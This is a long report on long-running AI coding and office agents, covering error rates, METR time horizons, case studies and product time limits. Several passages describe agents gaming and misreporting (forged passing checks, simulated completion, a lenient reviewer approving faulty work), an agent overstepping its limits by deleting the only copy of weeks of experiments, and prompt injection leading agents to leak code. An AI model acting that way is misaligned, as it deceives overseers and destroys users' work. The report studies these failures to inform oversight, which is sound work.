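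In the design that worked, a planner receives the user's instructions and writes no code. It divides the work into tasks and creates sub-planners for parts that are still too large. Each worker receives one task and its own copy of the code. It returns its changes with a report on what it did, any potential problems and where it departed from the task. The planner reads the report and issues more tasks. This system made about ten million tool calls in a week without human intervention.

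Delegating work to helper agents shortens the record much as compaction does. Anthropic's helper agents may each use tens of thousands of tokens on a question and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The lead agent's context stays small but lacks whatever the summary leaves out.

The third role is the reviewer. Agents that grade their own work rate it highly even when it is plainly mediocre, so the engineer at Anthropic used one agent to build and another to judge. Before each stage, the two agreed in writing on what would count as finished, including 27 criteria for the level editor in a program for making video games. The reviewer then used the program in a browser and sent back a list of faults. This arrangement cost over twenty times as much as a single agent, but it produced a game that responded to the controls, unlike the single agent's.

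At first, the reviewer would find a real fault, decide it didn't matter, and approve the work. The engineer had to revise its instructions several times. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes Cursor's solution, which is to combine reviewers that see different things. One reads the worker's whole record, another reads only the result, and some run on different models. The benefit depends on how different the reviewers are. Two reviewers that each catch 70% of errors will together catch 91% if they miss errors independently, but only 70% if they miss the same ones.

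### How errors add up

These checks matter because even rare errors compound. If errors are independent and a single uncorrected one ruins the job, a run of n steps succeeds with probability (1 − e)^n, where e is the rate of uncorrected errors per step. At a rate of 0.1%, a 3,000-step run has about a 5% chance of success. If checks catch and correct nine errors in ten, the rate falls to 0.01% and the chance rises to about 74%. With those checks, a run can be ten times as long, or 30,000 steps, before its chance of success falls to about 5%.

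*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same assumptions to calculate how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to a given level, s. If the error rate per step is e, that length is ln s / ln(1 − e) steps. For a 50% chance of success, this gives 693 steps at an error rate of 0.1% and 6,931 at 0.01%. The paper points out that small gains in accuracy per step therefore have large effects. An improvement from 99.9% to 99.99% looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

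*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the idea to time. If the risk of failure is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Constant risk is the article's baseline, and real runs depart from it.

Errors come in clusters. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs, and the software and computer-use runs had a label for each step. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step, compared with 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. For the same total number of errors, clustering leaves more runs with no errors and puts more errors in the rest. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research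 on long tasks, therefore calls independent compounding of errors "a useful null model" and predicts that runs will go either well or very badly.

An agent can make an error and still complete its task. The software agents that Rahman and colleagues studied usually overlooked their mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or error message exposed the problem. The computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of their tasks, because they had little feedback on whether a repair had worked.

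*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models this with three states: clean, contaminated by an error, and failed for good. At each step, a contaminated run has a chance r of recovering and a chance b of failing, so it recovers before it fails with probability r/(r + b). If b is 5%, an agent recovers from nine errors in ten when r is 45%, but from only half when r is 5%. Over a long run, detecting errors quickly therefore matters more than almost anything else.

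Nine in ten is optimistic for agents left to themselves. When no error message appeared, the agents that Rahman and colleagues studied noticed their first mistake in about one run in seven. The best of six leading models tested as judges found the exact step of the first mistake in less than a third of runs. A small model trained for this task did considerably better. But the runs averaged about 30 steps in software and computer use, and none went much beyond 200, so these error rates may not hold for a run of several thousand steps.

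### How long runs go wrong

Agents often drift from what the user wanted because of how the request was written. Cursor told agents building a browser to implement the specifications, the documents that define how web pages work, and they spent their effort on features that hardly any page uses. They also brought in existing software libraries, although they were supposed to build the browser from scratch. Lin blames the instructions, and the instructions for a later run listed the forbidden libraries. A person who checked the work after an hour could have made the same correction much sooner.

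False completion is harder to spot. During a four-hour run at Anthropic, an agent built a music program with a record button that switched on and off but captured no sound. The reviewing agent caught this in its second round. Rahman and colleagues found that 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that looked correct on its own. Someone who reads only the last message may therefore miss the failure.

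Rahman and colleagues found runs in which agents faked success by writing placeholder solutions, simulating a finished job or forging a passing check. This happened mostly in open-ended scientific tasks, where no automatic test could expose it. Rules against cheating help only while they remain in the agent's context, and compaction removes many of them.

Agents can look highly productive without making progress. When Cursor ran xAI's Grok 4.5 in its older system, the agents saved 68,000 changes in about two hours, roughly 70 times the pace of the newer system. Most of those changes appear to have been busywork. According to Lin, the agents' changes conflicted more than 70,000 times, 1,173 different agents edited the same file, and the project ended up with three packages for the same database language. Conflicts were still becoming more frequent when the engineers paused the run.

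The most serious cases involve permanent damage. Rahman and colleagues identified 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible, and many came late in a run as the context filled up. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it found, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks. The run still counted as solved. A duration limit would have prevented this only if it had expired before the deletion, whereas a harness that required approval for deletions could have stopped it at any point in the run.

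## What a stated run length shows, and what outside checks found

A long run is weak evidence of ability, because a goal loop can restart almost any model each time it stops. If two models do the same job equally well, one in four hours and the other in ten, the slower model's developer can advertise the longer run. An agent that cannot solve its task may run longest, because only its budget will stop it.

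The difficulty of a long run also depends on the kind of work. An agent that fixes a hundred unrelated faults, spending fifteen minutes on each, works for 25 hours without needing to remember its earlier fixes. Debugging one large system for 25 hours is much harder, because each repair can expose a problem that makes sense only in light of earlier repairs.

A single successful long run, even on a hard task, doesn't show how often the agent fails. An agent that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and a developer can publish that success without disclosing the rest. Even if the developer made only one attempt and it worked, the result would not rule out a true success rate as low as 5% by the usual statistical standard. Ruling out rates below 80% would take 14 successes in a row.

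To check a claim about a long run, an outsider would need to know:

- the task, including the instructions and any code, tests or plans the agent started with;
- the output, in a form that other people can run and inspect;
- the cost, in money or tokens;
- the number of attempts, including those the developer abandoned;
- every human intervention, from answering a question to restarting a stuck agent;
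- the success rate on similar tasks, which the developer should choose before seeing any results.

Anthropic published none of these with its thirty-hour claim for Sonnet 4.5. Developers have published much more about some of their engineering projects, but hardly ever a success rate. METR is the best source for success rates.

### How METR measures ability

METR's time horizon measures how hard a task an agent can complete, not how long it can act alone. To calculate it, METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks, it only has an estimate of the human time. Each agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time.

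On the curve, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are (h/t)^k, where t is the time a task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and k describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The odds are even when t equals h. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the odds are four to one.

An agent with a two-hour horizon may succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Letting the agent try again does not help a customer whose task is among those it always fails.

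The human times also come from people who are new to the task. A new hire or freelancer could do a two-hour task in METR's collection in two hours, but someone familiar with the project might need much less. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a program can score. Horizons can be far shorter in other fields. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

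### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: a day's run and a horizon under three hours

OpenAI reported in November 2025 that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had run for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations. In its own report on the model, METR estimated the 50% time horizon at about 2 hours 42 minutes (95% confidence interval 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes) and the 80% horizon at about 30 minutes (interval 9 to 80 minutes). METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR also accepted some of OpenAI's assurances without checking them, including that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's abilities.

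OpenAI and METR can both be right, because OpenAI reported how long the model ran and METR estimated how long the tasks would take a person. For example, a programmer might ask the model for a refactor made up of 240 separate changes, each of which would take a person half an hour. By METR's estimate, the model would get about 80% of them right on the first attempt. If tests catch every failure and the model retries until each change passes, it needs about 300 attempts. At just under five minutes per attempt, it finishes the refactor in 24 hours.

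A person would have needed 120 hours for this refactor, but it contains no task longer than half an hour, so it would not count as a 120-hour task in METR's sense. The refactor also depends entirely on the tests, because the model has practically no chance of getting all 240 changes right the first time. The example assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of working. If the model could never get one of the changes right, as happened with a third of GPT-5's tasks, it might spend the whole day on that change, and the run would still last 24 hours.

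METR's two estimates imply a k of about 0.82, which gives the model roughly a 14% chance of completing a single task that takes a person 24 hours. If the risk of failure were constant over time, the chance would be about 0.2%. Few of METR's tasks were that long, so neither figure is reliable, but both are far below 50%.

The token limit probably did not lower METR's estimate much. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, the largest budget it had used until then, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. Using OpenAI's own Codex harness didn't help either. METR estimated a horizon of less than an hour with it, although on a somewhat different set of tasks, and suspected that OpenAI had designed the harness for other kinds of work. The treatment of cheating and faulty tasks mattered more. The horizon would have risen to 3 hours 50 minutes if METR had counted runs in which the model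 cheated as successes, and to 3 hours 28 minutes if it had left out seven problematic tasks, but both figures are far below 24 hours.

For unattended work, even the 80% horizon may be too generous. METR's note on limitations says some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are damaging and hard to spot. Extending the Codex-Max curve to 98% gives a task of about a minute and a half. This is only an illustration, because METR says it would need about 300 very different tasks of each length to measure reliability at 99%. The upper end of the curve also depends heavily on the method. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), reasonable alternative curves doubled some recent models' 80% horizons and cut 50% horizons by up to 35%.

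### The horizon in November 2026

Horizons have grown so quickly that METR has had trouble measuring them. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave its horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explained that the model could do nearly every task in the collection, which left too few hard ones to locate its limit. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

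METR then added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers. It found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them.

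These 27 hours are the time a person would need, so they can't be compared directly with the 24- or 30-hour agent runs that developers advertised in 2025. An agent working four times as fast as a person would finish such a task in less than seven hours. The best models of late 2026 may therefore run for less time than Codex-Max did while completing much larger tasks. At that speed, an eight-hour limit on runs would still allow more than three days of a skilled person's work.

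The growth rate is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that was not tested.

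The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans also adds more difficulty at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Tasks hardly became more difficult for the AI systems as the time humans needed rose from about 2 minutes to 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

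A more serious doubt concerns work that a program cannot score. METR included some in its November tests, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) described the results. Models designed new tests of AI ability, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score. But an agent that can work for hours to pass a test may still do poorly at deciding what is worth testing.

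OpenAI's internal figures suggest that agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, the company published success rates. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models.

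OpenAI's September announcement was about what its system could do, so one success on a task of several days would be enough to justify it. Someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone overnight needs the November figures. In those figures, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time is roughly two to four hours for OpenAI's own research, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The comparison is rough because the two organizations used different tasks and may have used different models.

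Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a much stronger case against METR's chart. He compares 80% horizons, the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time. An extrapolation for the best models in September gives 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's agents and 9 minutes for Google's. Naam attributes the gap to tests that favour tasks with a clear right answer over messier real work.

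The factor of 133 overstates the difference. The 26.7 hours is a projection from models' scores on other tests, and when Naam matches the models, the ratio for OpenAI falls to 33. Impossible requests are another problem, as Naam acknowledges. If more than a fifth of the requests at every length were impossible or too vague to satisfy, no agent could reach 80%, and even a very capable one would have a measured horizon close to zero. Still, employers do make vague requests, and someone who leaves an agent running overnight has to deal with the results in the morning. METR's numbers are almost certainly too high as a guide to unattended office work, though Naam's may be too low.

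### Devin and its first users

Cognition's Devin was the first product to promise this kind of independence to a wide audience. Wu called it "the world's first fully autonomous AI software engineer" in March 2024. Three days later, Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) stated that Devin had resolved 13.86% of the issues in a collection of real faults and requests from open-source projects, as judged by automatic tests. Earlier systems working without help had done far worse, but Devin still failed on about six issues in seven.

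When Devin went on general sale that December, customers could test it themselves. The research company Answer.AI tried it for a month and published the results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). Of 20 tasks, which included new projects, research and changes to existing code, Devin failed at 14, succeeded at 3 and had inconclusive results on 3. Early successes, such as connecting one online service to another, had raised expectations, but Devin then struggled with jobs that looked easier.

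Answer.AI's staff spent a lot of time trying to rescue failed attempts, and found this more frustrating than the failures. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* adds that they could see no pattern in which tasks would work. This matters for unattended runs because customers who can't predict which tasks an agent will fail at have to check everything, instead of just doing those tasks themselves.

An engineer at another company, Liquid AI, reported similar results in *Testing Devin* (2024). The engineer gave Devin ten tasks on the company's chat application, at a cost of $212. Devin completed the simplest task and part of another. Across the two trials, it fully completed 4 of 30 tasks, or 13%. This is close to Cognition's test score of 13.86%, but partly by luck, since the tasks were different and the samples small. Still, buyers who relied on that score would have been less surprised by these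 results than buyers who took "fully autonomous" literally.

Liquid AI kept its subscription. Four months later, the same engineer wrote in *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) that the most important lesson was to expect Devin to do only 30 to 50% of a job. Left alone, Devin could work very hard at getting out of a dead end. For example, to test a complicated function, it would keep adding stand-ins for other parts of the program and never get them all to work. The engineer solved this by splitting the function into smaller ones that were easier to test. A person had to notice the dead end and choose a different approach, and an agent running unattended overnight doesn't have that help.

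### A browser, a compiler and a port

Outsiders could examine the code from the largest projects of 2026. Cursor's browser was the most disputed of these. Lin reported that the agents had written over a million lines in about a thousand files, while Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, wrote of more than three million. Cursor gave no cost in dollars, but Lin mentioned trillions of tokens across the company's long-running experiments. At an assumed average price of one dollar per million tokens, each trillion would cost a million dollars.

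Programmers who downloaded the code soon after the announcement complained that it would not compile. Cursor's own automatic builds were also failing, and there were no instructions for building the browser. Cursor then repaired the code and added instructions, which Willison followed to get a browser that showed legible pages with obvious glitches. The complaints and Willison's result were both accurate, since they concerned different versions of the code. Critics also objected to the borrowed libraries.

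Lin later explained why a system like this can leave broken code behind. When Cursor required every saved change to be free of errors, agents delayed each other, and one small fault could halt many of them. So Cursor tolerated a low, steady rate of errors and relied on other agents to fix them. Lin suggested a separate clean-up pass before each release. A week of continuous work therefore doesn't guarantee a usable product when it ends. Cursor's engineers also did considerable preparation, designing, testing and discarding several ways of organizing the agents before the run that made the news.

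Cursor did not present the browser as a finished product. Jonas Nelle, one of its engineers, told Goldman that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today", but that earlier models could not have done as well. Bill Chen, who tests models at OpenAI, defended run length as a measure, arguing that the length of a task that a system can complete autonomously and coherently is a very good indicator of how intelligent and general it is. His argument is sound if "length" means the size of the task and somebody checks that the agent completed it, but not if it means the number of hours the agent stayed switched on.

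Anthropic's C compiler is easier to judge because Carlini published its cost, test results and a list of faults. Sixteen agents wrote about 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. Even if all sixteen had worked around the clock for two weeks, the average session would have lasted less than three hours. The project is better evidence that many agents can continue each other's work than that one agent can stay on task for two weeks.

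The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard collections that Carlini tried, and it could build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. But it relied on GCC, a compiler that people have developed since the 1980s, for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Its assembler and linker, the parts that produce the final program, were still unreliable, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. The programs it produced ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations switched off. Towards the end of the project, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked.

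Carlini wrote almost none of the compiler but did much of the work that made it possible. He built the loop that restarted the agents, found high-quality tests, and wrote new ones when he saw how the agents were failing. At one point, all sixteen agents got stuck compiling Linux because each hit the same fault, fixed it and overwrote the others' repairs. Carlini then had GCC compile most of Linux and the new compiler only a random selection of files, so that each agent had a different fault to work on. Without that change, the agents could have run for many more hours and achieved very little.

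The compiler's agents could compare their work with a finished program at every step, which a human team starting a new kind of program could seldom do. The agents that rewrote Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, could do the same. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how Claude converted about 535,000 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so this is again a developer's account of its own model.

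In Sumner's account, one engineer supervised Claude throughout, so the run was not unattended. The port was still a much stronger result than the browser, because it started from software that people already used and the new version had to do the same job. Developers can fairly reply to criticism of Devin and the browser that these were early demonstrations and that later models did better. One success is enough to show that something is possible, and going from Devin's simple tasks to a port of half a million lines is real progress. But it is only one success, and Sumner knew the original program better than almost anyone, so it is limited evidence for a customer who wants to leave the next port unwatched.

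A single engineer also cannot supervise work on this scale by reading all the code. Covering just the 535,000 lines of the original in 11 days would mean reading more than one line per second, twelve hours a day, without a break. The engineer can watch the tests, look at samples and step in when an agent gets stuck, but most of the code goes into the finished program unread by any human.

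## Background and always-on products, and the time limits built into them

OpenAI released the cloud version of Codex on 16 May 2025. Until then, programmers had mostly used AI tools that suggested code in the editor and waited for a response. With cloud Codex, the user submitted a task through ChatGPT and the agent worked on it unattended. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), a task typically took between 1 and 30 minutes. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex*, put it at about 8 to 10 minutes.

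Each task ran on its own isolated cloud machine with a copy of the user's code. The agent could edit files and run tests there but had no internet access. When it finished, it saved its changes with a record of the commands and test results. The user could then ask for revisions, copy the changes or open a pull request, a proposal to merge them that colleagues can review. Users could watch the agent in real time but could not correct it while it worked, so the main check was their review at the end.

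OpenAI described the 30 minutes as typical and did not announce it as a limit. In *OpenAI Codex Team*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, two members of the team said that users often couldn't specify half an hour's work precisely in advance, which was a reason to have the agent propose a plan before starting. They also said that the model sometimes gave up on a complicated task, with the excuse that it didn't have enough time.

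Short runs could still add up to a lot of unattended work. Alexander Embiricos, the product lead, considered it a good sign when a new user started 20 tasks in a day or even an hour. Twenty half-hour tasks would total ten hours of agent work. Embiricos also recommended giving the agent several attempts at a hard problem. At 1 a.m. before the launch, an engineer submitted the same animation bug four times, and only the fourth attempt fixed it.

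### Rivals and permissions

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, announced its Copilot coding agent three days after Codex. A developer starts the agent by assigning it a reported fault or request. It works in GitHub's cloud, behind a firewall that restricts internet access, and can save changes only to a separate branch of the project. It submits the result as a draft pull request, and someone other than the person who assigned the task must give the required approval.

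Google opened its agent, Jules, to the public the next day. Jules copies the project to a virtual machine in Google's cloud and shows the user a plan before it changes any code. Cursor made its background agents generally available in June. A programmer could start one from the editor and carry on with other work while it worked on a remote machine. Cursor gave these agents internet access and let them run every command without asking. The company warned customers that malicious text on a web page could trick an agent into leaking their code.

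Claude Code began as a program that ran on the user's own computer, and Anthropic added a cloud version in October 2025. A user could start a task from a browser, close the laptop and return to a finished branch of code. By default, Anthropic restricted the agent's internet access to approved sites and let it save changes only to the branch it was working on.

OpenAI soon expanded what Codex could do. It let users switch on internet access on 3 June 2025, 18 days after launching Codex without any. In April 2026, it enabled Codex to operate the user's own computer and remember what it had learned from earlier actions. Two months later, OpenAI agreed to buy Ona, whose technology would give Codex suitable environments for long-running tasks (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI's latest acquisition could see big changes on the way for Codex*).

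### Long jobs and scheduled office work

In February 2026, Cursor turned the kind of agent it had used for its browser experiment into a product. Customers start these agents on a website and receive the result as a pull request. According to Cursor's *Long-running Agents in Research Preview*, the agents plan first, then complete difficult work without human intervention. Cursor said they produced larger changes that needed fewer obvious corrections. It offered them only to customers with its more expensive subscriptions but announced no limit on running time.

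Claude Cowork, which Anthropic introduced in January 2026, brought a similar way of working to people who don't program. The agent can read and change files in a folder the user chooses and use connected services such as email. Anthropic then added scheduled tasks, which let the user save a request for the agent to repeat hourly, daily or weekly. HatchWorks, a consultancy, notes that a scheduled task has full access to the tools the user has connected.

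At first, Cowork was poorly suited to unattended use. One person who tested it had to approve every action. Scheduled tasks ran only while the user's computer was awake and the app was open, so if the laptop was closed, the agent could skip a six o'clock briefing without warning. This restriction was technical, and it ended about seven weeks later, when Anthropic released a cloud version that ran on its own machines even with the laptop closed.

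Anthropic gave programmers a comparable feature called Routines. A routine can start on a schedule, when another program sends it a request, or when something happens on GitHub. For instance, if a colleague proposes a change at midnight, Claude can review it before morning. The user decides in advance which kinds of events start the agent but may not know when it will run.

ChatGPT Work, released in July 2026, can also start tasks on a schedule or in response to an event. Ars Technica reported that users can follow its tasks from a phone and that it waits for approval of "important actions". It therefore pauses because of what it is about to do, not how long it has worked. If a task involves no important actions, the user may see only the result.

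### The limits and the reasons for them

Few of these products set a fixed limit on the length of a single run. Most limited something else, such as the number of tasks or total usage under a subscription.

| Product | Built-in limit | Main reason | How it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Codex, May 2025 | No fixed run length announced; usage limits to follow after a free introductory period | Cost | OpenAI advertised runs of several hours from September 2025 |
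| GitHub Copilot coding agent, May 2025 | A session times out after about an hour; monthly allowances for model requests and computing time | Reliability, cost | From July 2025, a whole session used one model request from the allowance |
| Google Jules, 2025 | 60 tasks a day during the public trial | Cost; learning how people used it | In August 2025, 15 a day for free users and 100 or 300 for subscribers |
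| Cursor background agents, 2025 | A spending limit, which the user sets | Cost | Long-running agents followed in February 2026 |
| Claude subscriptions, including Claude Code | A usage allowance that resets every five hours | Cost, computing capacity | Anthropic added weekly limits in August 2025 |
| Claude Code's /loop command, 2026 | A recurring task expires after three days | Loops that users forget | Extended to seven days |
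| Claude Code Routines, 2026 | At launch, 5, 15 or 25 runs a day, depending on the plan | Cost, computing capacity | — |
| Claude Cowork scheduled tasks, 2026 | The user's computer must be awake | Technical | Removed in the cloud version |
| ChatGPT Work, July 2026 | No number of hours announced | — | — |

GitHub's time-out is the closest thing in the table to a limit on run length. GitHub mentions it in its advice on stuck sessions, which suggests that it is meant to clear away failed work. The change to GitHub's charges made long sessions more attractive. At first, every request the agent sent to the model counted against the customer's allowance, so longer sessions used more of it. After July 2025, a session of fifty requests used the same amount of the allowance as a session of five, though it could still use more computing time.

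On 28 July 2025, Anthropic told subscribers that it would introduce weekly limits a month later, in addition to the allowance that reset every five hours. It was responding to customers who ran Claude Code in the background around the clock, and to others who shared accounts or resold access. One customer on a $200 monthly plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

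The limits still allowed an agent to run all week. Anthropic estimated that a customer on the $200 plan would get 240 to 480 hours of Claude Sonnet 4 a week. A week has only 168 hours, so the estimate counts each agent's hours separately. It would cover one agent running continuously, or nearly three at the upper end. The same customer would get only 24 to 40 hours of the more expensive Opus 4. Subscribers to the $20 plan would get 40 to 80 hours of Sonnet 4, though the actual figure depended on project size and how they used the agent.

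Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 a month after the limits took effect. If it used up the limits at the same rate as Sonnet 4, a thirty-hour run like the one Anthropic advertised would have taken 38% to 75% of the $20 plan's weekly allowance, so it would have been permitted. Anthropic removed the separate cap on Opus in November 2025, when it released Opus 4.5, which was cheaper to use.

A weekly limit counts all of a customer's agents together, unlike a limit on the length of each run, and it loosens less as models speed up. In October 2026, OpenAI offered a Codex mode that generates text up to eight times as fast, at 300 tokens a second, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI开发者工具升级* (2026). At that rate, an agent would produce 540,000 tokens in 30 minutes, compared with 67,500 at standard speed, so a limit in tokens would stop the faster agent eight times as soon.

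A weekly usage limit doesn't require anyone to check what the agent has done. When the allowance resets, or the customer buys more, the agent can continue from where it stopped with the same mistakes. A developer that wanted a safety limit could use the existing usage counter and require a person to review the work before the agent continued.

The expiry of /loop tasks comes closest to a limit with a safety purpose. The /loop command makes Claude Code repeat a request at intervals while a session is open, for example to check whether a new version of a website has gone live. According to Anthropic's documentation, the expiry limits how long a forgotten loop can run. Zittrain's proposal for a "time to live" on agents addresses the same concern on a much larger scale. The user can recreate the task before it expires or use another kind of schedule that lasts longer.

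These developers' safety restrictions mostly limited what agents could access or do, rather than how long they could run. OpenAI disabled internet access, GitHub and Anthropic confined changes to a separate branch, and ChatGPT Work asks before taking important actions. Microsoft's 2023 limits on its Bing chatbot were a response to bad behaviour in long exchanges, but they applied to conversations, not agent runs.

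A limit's purpose affects how long it is likely to last. A developer has good reason to raise a cost limit for customers who pay more, as Google did with Jules, and to drop a reliability limit once the agent can work longer without getting stuck. A safety limit would have to stay in place in both cases. The history of these products gives little evidence of whether developers would keep one, because they have hardly tried limiting run length for safety.

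### Always-on agents

In early 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people could install on their own computers, made always-on assistants popular. Fortune (2026) quoted the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who ran his agent on a small desktop computer, as writing that a user wakes up to find the agent "has done eight hours of work while you slept". The work included reading a thousand pages, drafting three project plans and booking travel. The agent may have been active for much less than eight hours.

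The large companies then offered their own versions. A consultant quoted by Tessl, a software company, welcomed a feature Anthropic released in March, saying it had OpenClaw's always-on feel without its "security nightmares". By October, *Nine agents now work while you sleep* (Dimache, 2026) could list products from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. These agents typically have their own computer and access to the user's accounts, and some can spend money.

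An agent can be "long-running" in two ways. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* distinguishes long-running execution, in which the agent's process works for hours or days, from persistent agency, in which the agent keeps an identity and memory from one task to the next. Codex working overnight on a refactor is an example of long-running execution, while an assistant that has stored a user's preferences for a year but works for two minutes at a time has persistent agency. Products often combine the two, although each needs a different kind of limit.

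Anthropic published a guide to the second kind, *Building always-on agents*, on 13 November 2026. According to the guide, such an agent is asleep most of the time, despite the name, which means that no software is calling the model and the agent uses no tokens. An event wakes it, it does a task and saves a record of what happened, and then it goes back to sleep. Anthropic calls each of these stretches of work a run, which fits the usual sense of the word if every event counts as a new assignment.

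Around the ordinary agent loop, developers build five components:

- an event inbox, which collects everything that might require the agent's attention;
- timers, which wake the agent at chosen times;
- memory, which carries information from one run to the next;
- permissions, which determine what the agent may do without asking;
- an outbox, through which its messages and results reach the user.

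The inbox is a list of events, such as emails and alarms, stored in a database so that it survives a crash. A small program adds each event to the list, and another program, the worker, takes events from it and starts the agent. If each event started the agent directly, two that arrived together could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. The list also records which events the agent has dealt with and can discard duplicates.

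Suppose the web shop with the wrong delivery dates has an always-on agent. At 3 a.m., a customer in Norway complains that the delivery date is wrong again. The complaint goes into the inbox, and the worker wakes the agent. Its memory includes a note about the earlier repair, so it checks the list of Norwegian holidays first and finds that Easter Monday is missing. Its permissions let it correct a test copy of the shop but not the live one. It puts a message in the outbox asking the owner to approve the change, sets a timer for 9 a.m. and goes back to sleep.

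If this agent handles 40 events a day and spends three minutes on each, it works two hours a day, or 730 hours a year. Because no run lasts longer than three minutes, a 30-minute limit on each run would never stop it, even if nobody checked its work all year. To have any effect, a limit would have to count the agent's total working time across all runs since a person last checked its work.

Some of the components are already on sale. Anthropic's hosted agents can run on a schedule, for instance to copy data every night or check compliance every week. Each scheduled run starts a new session, and the customer can pause, resume or archive the schedule, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memory files that last between sessions, with controls on which agents may use them and a log of changes. Several agents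 can share the same files. A false note could therefore affect many short runs, just as an early mistake can affect the rest of a long one, but a reviewer can use the log to trace it.

Cloudflare's *Long-running agents* describes a similar arrangement. The internet company tells developers to treat agents as lasting identities, not as processes that are always on. An agent on its system can exist for months and survive restarts because its data and schedule are in storage, but it loses anything held only in working memory when the system shuts it down. Cloudflare recommends one method for active work that takes minutes and others for heavier jobs or work that must recover from a crash.

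Anthropic attributes the return of always-on agents largely to better and cheaper models. The newest models are better at judging what the user wants and when to check in. On one test of long coding tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5, and the saving on typical work was 40%. It also costs less to wake an agent that finds nothing to do.

A few agents run continuously. Researchers at MIT and the Laude Institute released an experimental harness for one in August 2026. In Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026), the agent keeps generating thoughts on topics it selects, even when nobody has sent it a message. A message from a person is added to the stream as another observation and doesn't start a session. A per-run limit would therefore have no natural starting point, although a developer could still count tokens or actions since the last review.

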